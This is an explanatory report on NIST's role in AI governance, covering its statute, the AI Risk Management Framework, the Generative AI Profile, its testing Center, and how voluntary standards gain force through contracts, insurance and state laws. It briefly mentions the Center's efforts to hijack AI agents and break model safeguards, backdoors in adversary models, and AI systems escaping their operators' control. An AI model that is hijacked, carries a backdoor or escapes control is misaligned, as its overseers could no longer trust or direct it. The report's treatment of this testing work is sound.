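# NIST's role in AI governance: voluntary standards, measurement, and the weight given to present harms and future risks

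## What is NIST, and what has it been asked to do about AI?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. It opened in 1901, was called the National Bureau of Standards for most of the century, and took its present name in 1988, when Congress rewrote its statute. Its scientists maintain the country's standards of measurement, sell materials that other laboratories use to check their instruments, and help private bodies write technical standards. Congress and successive administrations have also asked NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, develop methods for measuring what AI systems do, and test the most advanced models. NIST cannot make anyone act on this work, but companies, agencies and legislatures use it, so people argue about what it should include.

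### Why a shared measure matters

Doctors compare a cholesterol result with a threshold, but the comparison is little use if two laboratories would report different numbers for the same blood. Laboratories once had this problem, and to help fix it NIST introduced a reference material in 1967, a pure cholesterol powder that it has updated and recertified every few years since. To calibrate an instrument, a laboratory makes solutions of known strength from the powder, measures them, and adjusts the instrument until its readings match the known values.

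NIST later produced a frozen human serum, *SRM 1951c*, for a second kind of check. One of its certified values is 152.0 ± 3.2 milligrams per deciliter of total glycerides, a group of blood fats. If a laboratory measures the same serum and gets 170, its method reads high by roughly 18 milligrams per deciliter. A result of 154 is within the stated uncertainty, so it isn't evidence of a problem with the method. The certified values expire on April 30, 2030, and are void if someone stores or uses the serum improperly.

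NIST has produced more than 1,300 reference materials since 1906, including a peanut butter that factories use to calibrate their machines. A buyer and a seller who both check against the same jar do not have to trust each other's instruments. Congress gave similar reasons in the findings that open NIST's statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It found that precise measurement helps American manufacturers compete in world markets, and that public safety and product compatibility depend on it.

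The cholesterol case works because chemists agree on what cholesterol is, can prepare a sample with a known amount of it, and can quantify their uncertainty. Much of NIST's difficulty with AI arises because nobody can prepare a sample with a certified amount of fairness or dangerousness.

### Regulations, standards, guidelines and tests

If an agency used its legal power to forbid employers from using a program that ranks job applicants until the program passed a test for racial bias, that order would be a regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, defines the government's terms in this area in a policy document called Circular A-119. There, OMB (2016) cites the World Trade Organization's term "technical regulation", which means a rule about products with which compliance is mandatory.

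Suppose instead that software makers, employers, civil rights groups and statisticians meet in a standards body and agree on how to run the bias test. They have written a voluntary consensus standard, and nobody must follow it unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. OMB reserves the name for standards that come out of a process with five attributes:

- openness, so that any interested party can take part on equal terms;
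- balance, so that no single interest dominates the decisions;
- due process, including notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way to settle conflicts;
- an impartial appeals process for complaints about procedure;
- consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement and "not necessarily unanimity".

NIST writes guidelines itself. It usually asks the public to comment on a draft, then decides the final text without a vote by any outside body. In late 2026, for example, NIST was seeking comments by February 22, 2027 on a draft about how to evaluate uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The finished document will be advice, not a consensus standard or a rule, though news reports often call all three "NIST standards".

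OMB's definition of a standard covers definitions of terms, test methods and sampling procedures as well as product specifications, but excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A procedure for comparing the ranking program's error rates between men and women could therefore become a standard, but the vendor's pledge to treat applicants decently could not. OMB also advises agencies that mainly empirical methods of measurement or testing ordinarily need less scrutiny before they go into a regulation than standards based on less objective factors.

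An evaluation is any planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an auditor might give the ranking program a thousand pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Fixed tasks let people compare systems, but they are also a weakness. In a March briefing to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt, and described an evaluation system that searches for new attacks instead. Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organization meets stated requirements. It ranges from a supplier's own declaration to certification by an outsider, and OMB does not prefer one over the other.

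### What Congress has told NIST to do

Section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), sets out NIST's basic powers. In it, Congress gave NIST thirteen functions, such as keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop ways of measuring, devising methods for testing equipment and systems (including the government's own), advising government and industry on technical problems, and cooperating with others to establish voluntary consensus standards. The section also lists thirty-two activities, from selling reference materials to researching computer security.

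Neither list authorizes NIST to license or ban AI products, or to inspect or fine the companies that make them. The last item is a catch-all, but it covers only activities "similar to those specified". NIST doesn't enforce weights and measures either. Congress told it to cooperate with the states to make their laws and inspection methods uniform, but the laws and the inspectors belong to the states. NIST also coordinates the government's standards work with the private sector's, but it has no "control or oversight" over what other agencies do, according to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards.

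Congress wrote explicit prohibitions for one field, cybersecurity. Since 2014 the statute has directed NIST to support voluntary, industry-led standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In doing so, NIST may not require specific solutions or products, or dictate how anyone designs them. Congress also barred federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using the information that companies share with NIST for this purpose to regulate them. These prohibitions apply only to NIST's cybersecurity work.

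The second text, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, explains why voluntary standards matter to the government. It requires every federal agency to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies in carrying out its policies. An agency may do otherwise if such a standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must explain the choice to OMB. Circular A-119 sets out how agencies should apply the Act, and it defines "impractical" broadly enough to include a standard that would be ineffectual for the agency's purposes or less useful than another one. Agencies' explanations go through NIST, and the system is still in use. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) continues a series that began in 1997.

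The 1995 preference applies to standards from consensus bodies, so it does not by itself oblige an agency to adopt a guideline that NIST wrote alone. This gives NIST a reason to take its AI work to standards bodies, and it has begun to do so with what it calls "zero drafts". These are first versions of a standard, which NIST prepares with public comment and then submits to a standards body to develop.

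Congress added AI to NIST's statutory duties in section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021 and is now section 278h–1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. NIST's mission under that section is to advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI; support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying it; support technical standards for trustworthy systems; and support standards and guidelines "by which to test for bias" in training data and applications. NIST must also take part in developing AI standards and work for ones that reflect the state of the technology and come from processes open to all stakeholders.

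The most consequential order was for a voluntary risk management framework, which NIST had two years to develop with other public and private organizations and must update periodically. Congress specified a good part of its contents. The framework has to:

- provide standards, guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks;
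- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, among them safety, security, robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, bias and ethics;
- include case studies of organizations putting it into practice;
- align with international standards as appropriate, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices;
- refrain from requiring anyone to use particular information or communications technology products or services.

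NIST fulfilled the order in January 2023 by publishing version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF. The ban on prescribing products resembles the cybersecurity clauses but is narrower, and Congress did not repeat the protection for information that companies share. If a developer lets NIST study its model, nothing in section 5301 bars regulators from using what NIST learns.

This section covers concerns raised by both sides of the later dispute. Bias is part of the mission, among the things NIST "shall" do. Security, safety and resistance to attack are in a longer list of research that the Director "may" support. They are also among the terms the framework must define, as are fairness and bias. In 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack. The section does not specifically mention biological or chemical weapons, or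 rank one kind of harm above another.

### Who does the work

Two parts of NIST do most of its AI work. The older is the Information Technology Laboratory, one of NIST's permanent research laboratories. The other is a unit for testing advanced AI, called the Center in this report. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and changed names again in the fall of 2026.

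In the March 2026 briefing, NIST gave the Laboratory three jobs: to change how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems, to help others make informed decisions about using AI, and to strengthen the American position in technical standards. The Laboratory's projects include the zero drafts, evaluations of generative AI across text, images, video and code, and a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which gives organizations resources for evaluating their own systems. The Center measures models' general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, examines models for dangerous skills in cyber, chemical and biological work, assesses Chinese models, and tries to hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It also chairs a task force through which defense, energy, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies pool their expertise.

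The two overlap, since both run evaluations and contribute to guidelines. Other parts of NIST play smaller roles. In August, NIST (2026) announced that its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure would carry out two efforts under the Genesis Mission, a national AI program. The White House also keeps adding requests. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 named NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, including security standards for AI data centers, a benchmark for deepfake detection tools, and a revision of the AI RMF.

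The Center has no power to demand a model, so it works by agreement. Under its memoranda of understanding, leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release and waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the safeguards. The Center shares its results with the developer in confidence. The statutes described above do not require companies to sign these agreements.

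The Center's present name uses a term that needs explaining. Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 made "super intelligence" (SI) the government's official term for AI. Friesen (2024), in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page that the agency revised in November 2026, notes that NASA is changing its communications to match. NIST had relabeled its own AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the day after the order. The technology is the same. On the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems, with six tasks:

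1. Develop guidelines and best practices, with other parts of NIST, for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and take the lead in unclassified evaluations of what AI systems can do that might endanger national security.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
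4. Assess the security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger or control a system's behavior.
5. Coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence agencies on methods and on the evaluations themselves.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with NIST staff for US dominance of international AI standards.

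This list came from the executive branch. It is almost word for word the list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 name change. One difference is that the earlier list twice named the Information Technology Laboratory as the Center's partner, while the current one refers to NIST staff. The Laboratory was still on NIST's list of laboratories at the end of September 2026.

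The second task is the most relevant to the argument over priorities. It requires the Center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" allows for other risks, though the same task limits these evaluations to national security. No task mentions bias or discrimination. In 2021 Congress gave NIST a duty to support tests for bias. That duty still binds NIST as a whole, so if the Center does not take it up, the work falls mainly to the Laboratory.

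### Present harm and prospective risk

A present harm is damage that AI systems in use are already doing to people. Examples include a face recognition match that leads police to arrest the wrong person, a program that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, and a ranking tool that marks down applicants of one race. A prospective risk is damage that has not occurred, or not at scale, but could result from a model's capabilities. The standard example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The word "demonstrable" in the Center's task list could refer to either, because testers can demonstrate a dangerous capability before anyone has suffered from it. Security can also involve present harms, such as a break-in that criminals carry out with an AI system's help.

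People disagree about how NIST should divide its attention. Some critics want its standards and measurements to give the harms AI causes now as much weight as the security risks of advanced models. Others want the security risks to come first, arguing that the worst of them could be catastrophic and that few institutions outside government can test for them properly.

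## What does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework ask an organization to do?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers both present harms and prospective risks, and each organization decides which of its own risks matter most. An organization that follows the framework works out what could go wrong with an AI system, tests for those problems, decides whether to go ahead, and records each step. The document is a little over forty pages long and applies to every kind of AI in every sector, so its instructions are general. A hospital, for example, might apply them to a triage model it wants to buy. The model would read each emergency patient's age, vital signs and complaint, and suggest how urgently a doctor should see that patient.

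### Risk, harm and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The triage model might rate heart attacks as non-urgent for 20 patients a year, and two of them might die as a result. It might also crash for one afternoon a year and make 60 people wait longer. To compare these risks, the hospital has to estimate the likelihood and damage of each. Many risk managers multiply the two, but NIST says only that risk is "a function of" both, and it gives no formula or scale for weighing deaths against hours of waiting.

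The definition works best for harms that are already happening, because an organization can count them, and is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never occurred. An accident that would kill a million people has an expected toll of one death a year if its yearly probability is one in a million, and a thousand deaths a year if it is one in a thousand. When nobody has the data to choose between those probabilities, an organization can't use the definition to compare the accident with the missed heart attacks.

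The framework distinguishes harm to people, to organizations and to ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, groups and society at large. If a hospital's AI model missed a heart attack, the untreated patient would be a harm to people, and a lawsuit against the hospital would be a harm to an organization. Ecosystems include connected systems as well as the natural environment, so a fault in a model used by hundreds of hospitals would count as harm to an ecosystem if it overloaded a region's ambulances.

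Against these harms NIST sets seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For the triage model they amount to the following:

- Valid and reliable: the model predicts urgency accurately for this hospital's patients, and goes on doing so.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them.
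- Accountable and transparent: people can find out how the hospital uses the model and who answers for it.
- Explainable and interpretable: staff can learn how the model reached a rating and what the rating means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects patients' data and their control over it.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not discriminate between groups of patients.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and relates accountability and transparency to all of them. Strength in one characteristic does not make up for weakness in another. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is highly secure but unfair, or accurate but impossible to interpret. The characteristics can also conflict. If the hospital removes language and ethnicity from its records to protect privacy, its statisticians can no longer check whether the model serves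 every group equally well. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but NIST says how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

Bias has a broad meaning in the framework. Systemic bias could enter the triage model through old records, if doctors used to take some patients' pain less seriously. Statistical bias could arise because the training data included few people who speak no English. Human-cognitive bias would appear if tired nurses stopped questioning the model's ratings. All three can occur without anyone intending to discriminate, and the last depends on the staff as much as the software. NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical" because their effects come from the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

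### The four functions, followed through one hospital

The working part of the framework, the Core, consists of four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something that should be in place. An organization may pick the subcategories that suit it, since NIST says the Core is not a checklist. Once it has a governance structure, it may take the functions in any order. A companion called the Playbook suggests actions for carrying out the functions.

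Govern concerns the organization as a whole. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the hospital's board assigns its chief medical officer to approve or reject the model. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, and Govern 6.2 for a plan in case a high-risk system from a supplier fails. The hospital enters the model in its inventory and writes a procedure for nurses to triage by hand when the model is down. It should also question the supplier closely, since NIST warns that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk and may tolerate more risk than the buyer would.

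In Map, the hospital establishes what the model is for and whom it could hurt. Triage nurses, emergency doctors, a data scientist, a lawyer and some patients might do this together. Map 1.1 covers the intended purpose and setting, and Map 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits. The team records that the supplier trained the model on data from adults, that nobody should use it for children, and that a nurse may always overrule it. For Map 5.1, the team estimates the likelihood and size of each possible impact, using reports of past incidents and the experience of other hospitals.

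Under Map 1.5, the organization must determine and document its risk tolerance. Suppose the hospital decides that the model may rate as non-urgent no more than 2% of the patients who turn out to need urgent care. It also decides that this error rate may not differ by more than one percentage point between patients who speak English and those who don't. Once it completes Map, the hospital should know enough to make what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision. If half its emergency patients were children, for example, it could reject the model before running any tests.

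Measure supplies the evidence. Measure 2.5 requires a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, and Measure 2.11 an evaluation of fairness and bias with documented results. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not work on the system as front-line developers. The hospital gives the job to its statisticians, since the emergency department is eager to have the model. For several months they run it silently while nurses triage as usual. Then they examine 1,000 patients who turned out to need urgent care:

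| Patients who needed urgent care | Number | Rated non-urgent by the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak English | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Do not speak English | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |

The overall rate is within the 2% limit, but the gap between the groups is five points, and the hospital allowed only one. NIST wants measurements reported with their uncertainty, which is large here because the sample is only 100 patients. The true rate for patients who do not speak English could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Under Measure 1.1, the statisticians also have to list what they could not measure. For example, a silent trial can't show whether nurses will defer to the model once they see its ratings.

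The framework does not prescribe the silent trial or any other test. In August 2026, NIST began to give more help with this step by releasing a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standards work in the United States, described the draft in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own evaluations. Comments closed on October 6.

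In the Manage function, the hospital acts on the results. Under Manage 1.1, the chief medical officer decides whether deployment should proceed. NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk. The officer could mitigate the risk by having nurses manually triage every patient who needs an interpreter. She could avoid it by rejecting the model and perhaps hiring more nurses instead, since NIST asks organizations in Manage 2.1 to consider alternatives without AI. She could transfer part of the cost to an insurer or the supplier, though this would not help the patients, or she could accept the risk.

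If she approves the model, Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the remaining risk. After launch, Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring, including ways for people to appeal or override the model's output. Under Manage 2.4, someone must have both the means and the responsibility to switch the model off if its performance departs from its intended use. If the hospital finds errors, it should tell the people affected, under Manage 4.3.

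### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The framework's most disputable feature is that, as NIST states, it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. If the chief medical officer took her last option, acceptance, she could raise the permitted gap between groups from one point to five, document the change and deploy the model without any safeguard. The hospital would still have carried out the subcategories it chose.

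NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk because, in its view, that level depends on the use and setting, laws and social norms, and an organization's priorities and resources, all of which change. If a law or industry rule already sets a limit, the organization should follow it. Otherwise, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself. NIST also had little room to impose limits, since Congress had ordered a voluntary framework.

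The AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to setting a limit where it says that development and deployment should stop safely if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk. NIST gives three examples: serious damage is about to happen, the system is already causing severe harm, or it poses a catastrophic risk. Either a present harm or a future risk can be reason enough to stop, but the organization still judges what counts as severe or catastrophic.

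NIST does rank risks by severity in one respect. Safety risks that could cause serious injury or death "call for the most urgent prioritization", whether the harm is present or future. A missed heart attack and a biological weapon both qualify, while a loan that a biased program wrongly refuses would not qualify on this ground.

One objection to letting organizations set their own risk tolerance is that other people may bear most of the harm. The hospital saves money if the model works, but patients bear most of the damage if it doesn't. NIST observes that the people a system may harm are not always its users, and it encourages organizations to consult them, but they have no veto. Also, two hospitals can use the same subcategories, get the same test results and make opposite decisions, so a patient who hears that a hospital follows the AI RMF learns something about its procedures but little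 about its error rate. The problem is worse with prospective risks. If a developer releases a model that could help someone start an epidemic, the developer's own risk tolerance determines the exposure of people who have never heard of the company.

One argument against an official limit is that no single number could suit both a triage model and a program that recommends films. Enforcing a limit would also require reliable measurements, and NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Legitimacy is another concern, because how many missed emergencies a society should accept is a political question, and a legislature or regulator has a better claim to answer it than a measurement laboratory. A hospital's written record is still useful without an official limit, since its board can question a change from "one point" in March to "five points" in June.

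In banking, a regulator has taken up what NIST left open. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with illustrative risk tiers and controls. NIST's division of labor makes sense where such a supervisor exists, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model that a developer sells into every sector, because no single supervisor is responsible for all its uses. NIST partly concedes this, writing that where the difficulty of specifying tolerances remains unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable".

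### The twelve risks of generative AI

The framework predates most organizations' use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or other content. NIST added a guide to these systems in July 2024, under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is a profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines twelve risks that such systems create or make worse:

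1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks, unauthorized use or exposure of personal information.
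5. Environmental impacts: damage from the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
8. Information integrity: easier production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
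9. Information security: easier hacking with the help of AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work without permission, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from outside suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted.

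NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically and does not rank them. Some were clearly already causing harm when it wrote the Profile. Image generators underrepresented women and racial minorities in pictures of chief executives or judges, and attackers had made language models reveal sensitive information from their training data. NIST also warned that confabulation, such as a false summary of a patient's records, could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Its passage on weapons, by contrast, opens with "In the future". The studies it relied on found that language models were only minimally more helpful than a search engine for planning a biological attack. Those studies are a poor guide to current models because the models they tested are now several generations old.

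NIST included only risks with some empirical evidence behind them and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. This rule favors present harms, since damage that has occurred leaves evidence. NIST still included weapons risks because researchers had begun to test for them, though the early results were mostly reassuring. But the twelve risks do not include an AI system escaping its operators' control, which many people who put future risks first consider the most serious danger.

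A footnote in the Profile raises a difficulty with the other side's central concern, which is that calling a disparity between groups a harm requires a baseline. Suppose that nurses working without the triage model misjudged 7% of urgent patients who spoke no English and 4% of those who did. With the model, the rates are 6% and 1%. Both groups are safer, but the gap between them has grown from three percentage points to five. Whether this counts as a harm depends on whether one compares the hospital with its own past or the two groups with each other. NIST acknowledges that views differ on this, and its own examples include only cases where a person ends up worse off than with no AI system.

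After the list, NIST suggests actions and ties them to subcategories of the original framework. Some are more specific than anything in the 2023 text, such as protecting whistleblowers and involving national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. Most of the actions concern four topics that a public working group had focused on: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. The organization again decides how much risk is acceptable. The actions include setting minimum thresholds for a go/no-go decision and keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, but NIST does not supply the thresholds or the hierarchy.

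NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, and these labels treat the risks less evenly than the alphabetical list does. In the Govern tables, the action on minimum thresholds is labeled for weapons information, confabulation and dangerous content. The plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk is labeled for weapons information, information security and information integrity. Neither is labeled for harmful bias or data privacy. Other actions, including independent evaluation, are labeled for bias, and the general rule about stopping covers any severe harm. But a company that worked from the labels alone would prepare to halt a model over weapons and might make no such plan for discrimination.

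### Evidence of use and evidence of less harm

It is hard to count how many organizations use the framework, because each may choose which subcategories to apply. A company that keeps an inventory of its AI systems and one that works through all 72 subcategories can both truthfully say they use the AI RMF. A meaningful survey would have to ask which subcategories an organization applies, to which systems, and whether it has ever delayed or rejected a system as a result. An audit could also check the answers against the organization's records. NIST collects examples of organizations that use or build on the framework, and directs readers to them on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. These examples show that some organizations have put the framework into practice, but not how common this is or whether it prevents harm.

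NIST did not claim to have evidence of that kind when it published version 1.0. It wrote that evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness, would be part of its future work. It also encouraged users to assess whether they had become better at managing risk. As of June 2026, NIST's page for the framework listed the Playbook, a roadmap, translations and other supporting material, but no evaluation of the framework's effect.

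NIST listed nine benefits it expected from the framework, including clearer documentation, explicit processes for go/no-go decisions, a stronger organizational culture, better information sharing and more capacity for testing. All nine are changes inside the organization. They could well lead to fewer wrongly triaged patients, but a hospital could achieve all nine while its error rate stayed the same.

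To test whether the framework reduces harm, researchers might follow forty hospitals that are adopting triage models, randomly assign half to start using the framework a year before the rest, and compare missed emergencies per 10,000 arrivals. Random assignment matters because careful hospitals are more likely to choose the framework and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. Even a randomized trial wouldn't work for future risks, because nobody can count the catastrophes that good procedures prevented. Researchers would have to measure something that comes earlier, such as how often a company's reviewers catch a dangerous capability that testers already know is there.

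### The revision and the next profile

Version 1.0 of the framework, released in January 2023, is still the latest published version, as far as NIST's public pages show. NIST called it a living document and promised a review with formal outside input no later than 2028. NIST began revising it sooner, after the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work. In August a notice at the top of NIST's online *Executive Summary* (2023) still described the new version as "in progress". NIST's list of recent AI news on December 5, 2026 included no revised framework, though that list omits some announcements.

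Govern 3, the category that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, is an obvious candidate for deletion. NIST has less freedom to remove fairness and bias, because Congress requires the framework to define both. The framework kept its name when NIST relabeled its AI topic page in September 2026.

NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined on April 7 in *Concept Note*. They expect operators to rely increasingly on AI in office computing and in the control systems that run physical equipment, where adoption depends on systems being trustworthy. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the profile will recommend specific risk management practices to operators in sectors such as energy, water and transportation, and NIST has invited these operators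 to join a community of interest that will help shape it.

The need for such guidance may be growing faster than NIST can write it. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. The paper discusses safeguards in general and does not test the AI RMF.

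A separate draft with a similar name, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, belongs to NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework. A preliminary version was published in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile covers securing AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defense, so a hospital could use it to protect the triage model from intruders. The hospital would still need the AI RMF to find out whether the model treats patients fairly.

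## How does a voluntary standard come to bind anyone?

NIST cannot make the hospital use either framework. A voluntary standard becomes binding when somebody with power over an organization demands it, such as a customer who may refuse to buy, an insurer who may refuse to pay, a legislature, or a judge deciding whether the organization was careless. Many of the clearest cases come from cybersecurity, where NIST's guidance is older than its AI work. Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*, says that NIST's voluntary security frameworks "gain teeth when procurement, audits, insurers, customers and regulators start expecting them".

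### Government purchasing

A contract can make a voluntary NIST standard binding, and fraud law can penalize contractors who misreport their compliance. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 is a guideline with 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. Defense Department contracts oblige contractors to follow it, and contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, but it did not correct its report until June 2023. In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly cheat the government.

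A president can also bind the government's own agencies. In 2017 an executive order told every agency head to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which stayed voluntary for companies. For AI, OMB set minimum risk practices for agencies in a 2024 memo, and the law firm Covington & Burling counted at least 31 agencies that had published compliance plans by October 4 of that year. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, after the change of administration. Rules of this kind can take hold quickly, and the next president can quickly withdraw them.

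### Private contracts and insurance

Companies that sell software to banks or hospitals often have to show an accountant's report on their security controls, known as a SOC 2 report. No law requires it, but a vendor without one may lose the sale. A similar practice is forming for AI agents. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, says in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accountants' professional body now offers SOC 2 examinations together with certification to AIUC's standard, which includes new technical tests every quarter.

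An insurer can enforce a practice by asking applicants whether they follow it. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had protected only its firewall this way, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. An insurer could likewise ask a hospital whether it tests its AI systems as the AI RMF suggests, and seek to cancel the policy if the answer was false.

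Contracts and insurance work best against losses that fall on the buyer or the insurer. A bank that buys insecure software may lose its own data, so it has a reason to demand proof that the software is secure. If a program that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects someone, that person has no contract with the program's maker, and the employer may never notice the error.

### State laws and safe harbors

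Several legislatures have used NIST's work to give people like that applicant some protection. One method is a safe harbor, a provision that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defense if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Following a framework is still voluntary, but a business that doesn't follow one can't use this defense.

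Colorado planned something similar for AI. Its 2024 act required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could show this care through a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. The act never took effect, so companies that adopted the AI RMF to prepare for it never received that legal benefit. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, after votes of 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, LawFuel reports. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and every reference to algorithmic discrimination, and leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law. In place of the old defenses, companies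 get 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies them, Byte Back (2026) notes. The law starts on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Texas does reward the use of NIST's work. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids a few uses of AI, including intentional discrimination against a protected class. The attorney general can seek between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot cure. Suppose a landlord's employee set up a screening program to reject tenants of one religion. The landlord has a defense if an internal review uncovered the violation and the landlord substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized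 framework. But under the act, unequal effects alone do not prove intent. A triage model that made more errors with patients who speak no English would probably not violate it, so the hospital would not need the defense.

A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the AI RMF, an international standard or a comparable framework. An operator could consider the AI RMF and still reject most of it.

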